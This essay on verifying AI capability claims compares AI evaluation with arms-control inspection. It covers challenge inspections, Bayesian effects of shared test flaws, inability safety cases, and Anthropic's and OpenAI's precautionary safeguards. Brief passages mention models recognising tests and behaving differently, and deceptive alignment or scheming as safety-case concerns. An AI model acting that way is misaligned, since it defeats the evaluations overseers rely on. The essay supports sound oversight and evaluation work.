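Both accounts could be partly right. A company needs rules about confidential information even when the recipient is a trusted evaluator, and somebody can break those rules while raising a legitimate concern. Outsiders can't tell which account is more accurate without seeing the messages and the investigation's findings. But the effect on auditing may be the same either way. If OpenAI's remaining staff conclude that a badly judged message to METR could get them fired, they will send fewer messages, and auditors will have fewer leads.

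### What would an AI challenge inspection require?

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand challenge inspections of one another, but nobody has a comparable right over AI models worldwide. The European Commission comes closest, but its powers cover only models on the European market. A foreign government, a rival company or a worried scientist can report a suspicion to the Commission but can't make it act. Seth and Sankarapu cite a 2025 scheme by Mauricio Baker and colleagues for verifying international agreements on AI, which includes site inspections and ways for personnel to report violations. Such a scheme would need an international agreement to take effect.

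Judging by the chemical weapons rules and by what tests of AI models need, a workable procedure would include at least the following:

1. *A specific accusation.* The accuser names the model and the claim it doubts, such as that the model is below CB-2, and gives its reasons.
2. *An immediate freeze.* The company preserves every version of the model and the relevant logs from the moment it receives notice. A host under the chemical weapons rules can keep inspectors out for five days, which is ample time to delete a file.
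3. *Proof of identity.* Inspectors compare the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint published earlier, so that the company can't substitute a weaker model.
4. *A boundary drawn around versions.* The inspection covers unreleased checkpoints and copies without safeguards as well as the product on sale.
5. *Permission to retrain.* Inspectors bring their own tasks and demonstrations, and fine-tune the model on the company's premises so that the weights never leave.
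6. *A report on access.* Inspectors state what they asked for and what the company refused, even if the details of the tests have to stay secret.

Inspecting an AI model would be easier in some ways than inspecting a laboratory. A frozen model doesn't decay, and a second team can repeat the first team's tests on an identical copy. The time limit would be harder to keep. Inspectors could train a model on a few demonstrations within the 84 hours that the chemical weapons rules allow, but they couldn't run a laboratory trial with novices like the one in 2025, which took 39 sessions. A short inspection would therefore be much better at exposing a false claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability than at confirming a true one.

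The choice of inspectors would probably cause the most trouble. American companies are unlikely to let Chinese officials retrain their best models, and Chinese companies have the same reasons to refuse Americans. An international team would reduce the fear of theft but not remove it, because its members would still be citizens of some country and would learn how the models work. If the accused state could demand an inspection in return, as the Soviet Union did in 1991, a government would have to ask its own companies to accept inspections before it could pursue a suspicion about a foreign company.

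Open-weight models avoid most of these difficulties. Anyone who doubts a claim about such a model can download the weights and start retraining it the same day, without giving notice or asking permission.

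## What standard of proof could a claim of absence meet?

For a closed model and a narrow claim, outsiders could plausibly meet the standard governments have used for missile treaties, which does not require proof that nobody is cheating. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s the United States considered a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it was highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to offset the danger. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted a stricter standard, which they called "effective verification", because they thought the Soviet Union would commit small violations that did political harm even if they brought no military advantage.

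In practice the two standards were similar. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated and advised on arms control for Reagan, testified in 1988 in favor of a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. He claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" that the Soviet Union could not deploy a militarily meaningful force for any length of time without the United States seeing some indication of it. Ford (2011) calls this the "Baker-Nitze test" in *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing*.

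Arms inspections have never given perfect confidence that something is absent, even when it is large. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, recalls that it took a long time to convince people that Iraq had no Scud missiles, even though Scuds are large and inspectors had unlimited access.

### What is significant, and what is in time?

Ford argues that when the United States and the Soviet Union each had 30,000 warheads, a verifier could miss many without upsetting the military balance. As the permitted number approaches zero, even a few warheads matter, so the verifier has to catch nearly all of them. A dangerous AI model is more like the second case, since one model can help any number of people.

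An improvement in novices' chances of making a weapon may not be significant if few of them try. Suppose 10 novices try each year and 1% of them succeed. A model that doubles their chances adds one success per decade. If 1,000 try, the same model adds ten successes a year. A threshold such as "doubles a novice's chance" therefore means little without an estimate of how many novices would try, and a public release may raise that number.

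Whether a warning comes in time depends on three durations. Verification is effective only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the last term is how long an attacker needs to cause harm after getting the model's help. Imagine that evaluators retest a closed model every three months, and that the company needs two weeks to confirm a bad result and switch the model off. A new way of bringing out the ability might then go unnoticed for three months, and people could use it for three and a half. If a biological attack takes six months of laboratory work, that schedule is good enough. If a cyberattack takes a week, it isn't, and the company needs strong evidence before release or safeguards that work immediately.

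A developer that publishes a model's weights can't switch off other people's copies, so its last chance to respond to a test result is before release. Discovering a dangerous capability later could still help others prepare. For example, software makers could fix vulnerable programs, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders more strictly.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) assesses each verification method partly by its chance of quickly detecting a violation by a highly motivated major government. It also considers the burden of false alarms. When nuclear inspectors get certain ambiguous results, they commonly re-establish a facility's entire physical inventory, which is slow and expensive.

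Somebody also has to act on the warning. Ifft considers the response to violations "probably the weakest aspect" of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. During the Cold War, many American analysts opposed treaties because they expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and do nothing. A developer that promises to retest its model should therefore specify which result would make it withdraw the model, and who would decide.

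### Where the comparison with biological weapons fails

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from the Biological Weapons Convention and four other international arrangements, and concludes that verification will probably be necessary for any AI agreement. By comparison, AI looks harder to verify in some ways and easier in others.

According to Hunger and Zmorzynska's *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2011), inspectors can establish serious violations of the Biological Weapons Convention but not compliance with it. The best result they can report is "no indication of non-compliance at this moment", and an inspected laboratory could start different work the next day.

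A frozen AI model doesn't change between tests, and any number of teams can test identical copies of it. Evaluators can also do their best to make a copy dangerous and measure how hard that is. Weapons inspectors can't run a similar test on a working vaccine factory, because nobody would let them convert it into a weapons plant to see how long it takes.

The comparison is too optimistic about AI in at least four ways:

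- *Abilities grow.* The Congressional Research Service notes that data collected under the 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons stays useful for as long as the two sides keep those weapons in service. Test results for a model can become outdated when somebody writes better software for running it, even though the weights haven't changed.
- *The model may respond to the test.* Soviet officials hid evidence from visitors, but their fermenters didn't know that anyone was inspecting them. A model may recognise a test and behave differently.
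- *Copies can be elsewhere.* Ifft expects small, easily hidden objects to be the hardest to find. Somebody could hide a vial of bacteria too, but would need people and equipment to grow it. A copy of a model needs only chips, which have plenty of innocent uses.
- *Nobody has to cheat.* A state gets biological weapons by deciding to make them. A model can acquire a dangerous ability from general training that nobody meant to be dangerous.

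The last difference affects how far trust can replace verification. The United States accepted simpler verification in later treaties with Russia partly because it saw less reason for Russia to cheat. An AI developer's honesty is much less reassuring, because an honest developer can be wrong about its own model.

### Repeating a test or changing it

How confident could outsiders become from tests that find nothing? Suppose they start with a 20% probability that a model has a dangerous ability. They run three independent tests, each of which would miss the ability 30% of the time. Assume also that there are no false alarms, so a model without the ability always gets a clean result. After three clean results, the probability that the ability is present is

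$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3^3}{0.2 \times 0.3^3 + 0.8} \approx 0.7\%$$

That looks excellent, but it depends on the tests being independent. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that one flaw blinds all of them. Perhaps the software around the model discards its reasoning, or the model recognises tests of this kind. The same three clean results now leave

$$\frac{0.2 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^3)}{0.2 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.3^3) + 0.8} \approx 3.0\%$$

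This is more than four times as high. More tests of the same kind won't fix it, because they remove only the part of the doubt that doesn't come from the shared flaw. Even after infinitely many clean results, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.1}{0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8} \approx 2.4\%$$

A test of a different kind, which doesn't share the flaw, does much better.

| Added after the three clean results | Probability that the ability is present |
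|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| One more clean test of the same kind | 2.6% |
| Any number of clean tests of the same kind | Never below 2.4% |
| One clean test of a different kind that misses 80% of the time | 2.4% |
| One clean test of a different kind that misses 30% of the time | 0.9% |

A rather bad test of a different kind provides about as much evidence as endlessly repeating a decent one. This is consistent with the VEREX finding that some measures gave better information when combined.

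Two tests count as different if the same mistake could not spoil both. A multiple-choice exam and a research exercise share a flaw if the same team runs both with the same inadequate tools. Fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task is less likely to fail for the same reason as prompting it, and a trial with human novices could fail for still other reasons.

Nobody can measure the 10% directly, and evaluators who haven't noticed a shared flaw will tend to underestimate it. They would then report 0.7% when the true figure was 3.0%. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* warns that poorly understood weaknesses in verification create a false sense of security, which makes governments less likely to pursue other protections. The same could happen with AI if a company dropped its safeguards because of a clean report.

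### Inability arguments

The standard inability argument, that a system is safe because it can't cause the harm, comes from Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. It has six premises:

1. A red team has worked out how users or the AI itself could cause unacceptable harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
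3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do such tasks.
5. The system will remain unable to do them throughout the "deployment window", even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
6. The red team is competitive with users and the AI at finding ways to cause harm.

This demanding argument claims that the system would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer published the weights and removed every restriction. Outsiders with the weights could check the third premise themselves, and the fourth with a comparison model. The second and sixth premises rest much more on judgement. The fifth is a prediction, which becomes harder as the window gets longer. For a closed model the window might be six months, but for open weights it lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy, and the red team would also have to match the efforts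 of everyone who might ever download the model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a simpler version that divides the claim into several "red lines" and gives evidence that the system crosses none of them. It warns that such a safety case might not be sufficient, even for near-term systems. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Goemans and colleagues, works the argument out for cyberattacks, where evaluators can grade many proxy tasks automatically.

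*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni et al., 2024) says that in late 2024 developers relied mainly on inability arguments to claim that their systems couldn't cause a catastrophe. Evaluators would estimate a system's chance of doing each task, then combine these estimates into an overall probability that it has the capability. A flaw shared by all the tasks would distort that probability, as in the calculation above.

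Since then, theorists have paid more attention to gaps in the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) criticises an argument that a model without stealth and awareness of its situation could not cause harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. Nobody had proved that every route to harm requires both abilities. The full safety case fixed this by examining each route separately and adding controls. An argument about weapons could have the same gap if, say, its proxy tasks all involved growing a virus but an attacker could buy one instead.

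*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from older safety-critical industries to a case about dangerous weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. It makes sense to treat the two together, because evidence that a model lacks a capability is much weaker if the model may be deceiving its testers.

Some of the new work still groups different kinds of claims together. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category of "intrinsic" arguments that includes both the claim that a system can't cause serious harm, however people modify or use it, and the claim that safety training makes the system refuse dangerous instructions. These should be in separate categories, because only the first could still hold after a developer publishes the weights.

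### An example of a claim that outsiders could check

Suppose that a developer releases a closed model, here called Model X, and wants to claim that it gives novices little help with laboratory work on viruses. A claim that outsiders could check might look like this:

| Part of the claim | What the developer would state |
|---|---|
| Scope | One set of weights, identified by a published fingerprint, with web search, a code interpreter, a fixed token budget and no safeguards. The claim doesn't cover expert teams or novel weapons. |
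| Attacker | One person without laboratory training, who has three months and $50,000, and who can't alter the weights. |
| Danger level | The model doubles the person's chance of completing a set procedure with a harmless virus, compared with using the internet alone. |
| Margin | The upper end of the 95% confidence interval must be below 1.5 times, not just below 2. |
| Evidence | A randomised trial with novices; proxy tasks given to a fine-tuned copy, with a comparison model to show that the fine-tuning works; and an outside team that chooses some of the tasks. |
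| Expiry date | Six months after the developer fixes the model and tools for testing. |
| Triggers for retesting | Any change to the weights or tools, a published technique that clearly improves results on a proxy task, a credible report of misuse, or theft of the weights. |

The numbers are invented to illustrate what such a claim would take. If 20% of people in each group completed the procedure, the trial would need about 190 people per group to bring the upper limit down to 1.5. If only 6.6% did, as in the internet group of the 2025 trial by Hong and colleagues, it would need about 660 per group. The researchers would want larger groups still, since chance could push the upper limit above 1.5 even if the model gave no help. They could also choose an easier procedure, but would then have to show that results on it are still evidence about the dangerous one.

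The margin and the expiry date depend on each other. Let $U$ be the upper limit from the trial, $L$ the danger level and $g$ the monthly rate at which better tools and techniques increase the model's effect. The claim is good for roughly

$$T = \frac{\ln(L/U)}{\ln(1+g)}$$

months. With $U = 1.5$, $L = 2$ and growth of 5% a month, this gives about six months. With growth of 10% a month, it gives three. Nobody has a reliable figure for $g$, and progress may come in jumps, so the triggers are needed as well as the date.

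The 2025 trial ran from June to August. If a claim is valid for six months, a trial that long would use up half of that time before anyone had the results. Developers could reduce this delay for later versions by using the slow trial to check how well quick proxy tasks predict real laboratory success, then relying on the quick tasks.

The claim assumes that an attacker can't alter the model's weights, so it would no longer apply as soon as someone stole them. For the same reason, the developer couldn't reuse the claim for an open-weight release.

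### Who has to prove what?

When tests can't settle whether a model is dangerous, the company must add extra safeguards if it has the burden of proof, but can release the model without them if its critics have the burden. In 2003, Iraq had to prove that it had no banned weapons, and could not because it had destroyed the evidence. An AI developer is in a better position because it can preserve the model for testing, and if it fails to meet the burden, it usually only has to add a filter.

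In May 2025 Anthropic took on the burden of proof when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger safeguards against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required them if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that threshold, as was the case with Opus 4.

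One of Anthropic's tests shows how close the decision was. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% and those who had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated that the models multiplied scores by 1.70 and 2.53 respectively, but every plan still contained critical failures.

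Anthropic's analysis of the threat had treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule the danger out. This caution was sensible because the groups were so small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, Opus 4's ratio would have been about 2.9, above the limit. The threshold of 5 was less sensible for this trial because no model could have reached it. Even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times the internet group's 25%.

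Anthropic uses "rule-out" evaluations, in which a poor enough result is supposed to show that a model is below a capability threshold, and "rule-in" evaluations, which are harder to run, to show that a model has crossed one. It could neither rule out nor confirm that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Anthropic observed in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that models take longer to assess as they approach a threshold. A developer is therefore most likely to lack an answer when a model is near the threshold, which is also when the answer matters most.

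Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without such safeguards. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Thinking was its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

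A major advantage of this rule is that nobody has to prove a capability is present before acting. It also gives developers a reason to invest in better tests, since only a convincing result lets them leave the safeguards off. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's decision as a model for other developers. Anthropic said it also acted early to practise using the safeguards before they became necessary.

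But safeguards block some legitimate work. In 2025 Anthropic expected false alarms in only a narrow range of traffic and a moderate rise in computing costs, and it planned to exempt trusted organisations. Its decision to loosen Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026 suggests that the blocks had come to hinder biologists substantially.

Suppose that the safeguards would entirely prevent the harm, and that the harm would be 50 times as bad as the burden of having them. The safeguards are then worth having if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50, or 2%. In the earlier example, three independent clean tests left a 0.7% chance, which would justify leaving the safeguards off. When the tests might share a flaw, the chance was 3.0%, which would justify keeping the safeguards on. More tests of the same kind could never change that decision, because they can't bring the chance below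 2.4%.

Precaution also means that outsiders have to check whether the safeguards work and the weights are secure, instead of whether the model lacks the ability. They can test a filter by trying to get past it, but *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on OpenAI's release, called a claim to have the required security controls "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". The rule is much harsher for open weights, because users can remove any safeguard and the only real precaution is not to publish them.

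The most serious problem arises when a precaution is so burdensome that it affects the judgement itself. Ford writes that American law once required sanctions on foreign companies that spread missile technology. President Clinton admitted in 1998 that such laws put officials under pressure to "fudge" their evaluation of the facts. Despite many reports that China had sent missiles to Pakistan, the State Department said for years that the evidence was insufficient. The government eventually acknowledged the transfers and waived the sanctions.

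A developer faces similar pressure if failing to rule out a capability would force it to stop. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, explaining that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

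The ambiguity Anthropic described is probably real, since even in 2025 it was hard to tell whether Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. But a company that finds its thresholds ambiguous just as they become burdensome can't expect outsiders to take its word on whether the ambiguity or the burden mattered more.

Clinton's waiver suggests a partial remedy, which is to separate the finding from the decision. A developer could say that it can't rule out a capability and explain why it is releasing the model anyway. Critics could then dispute its reasons, and the developer would have less incentive to claim that the capability is absent.
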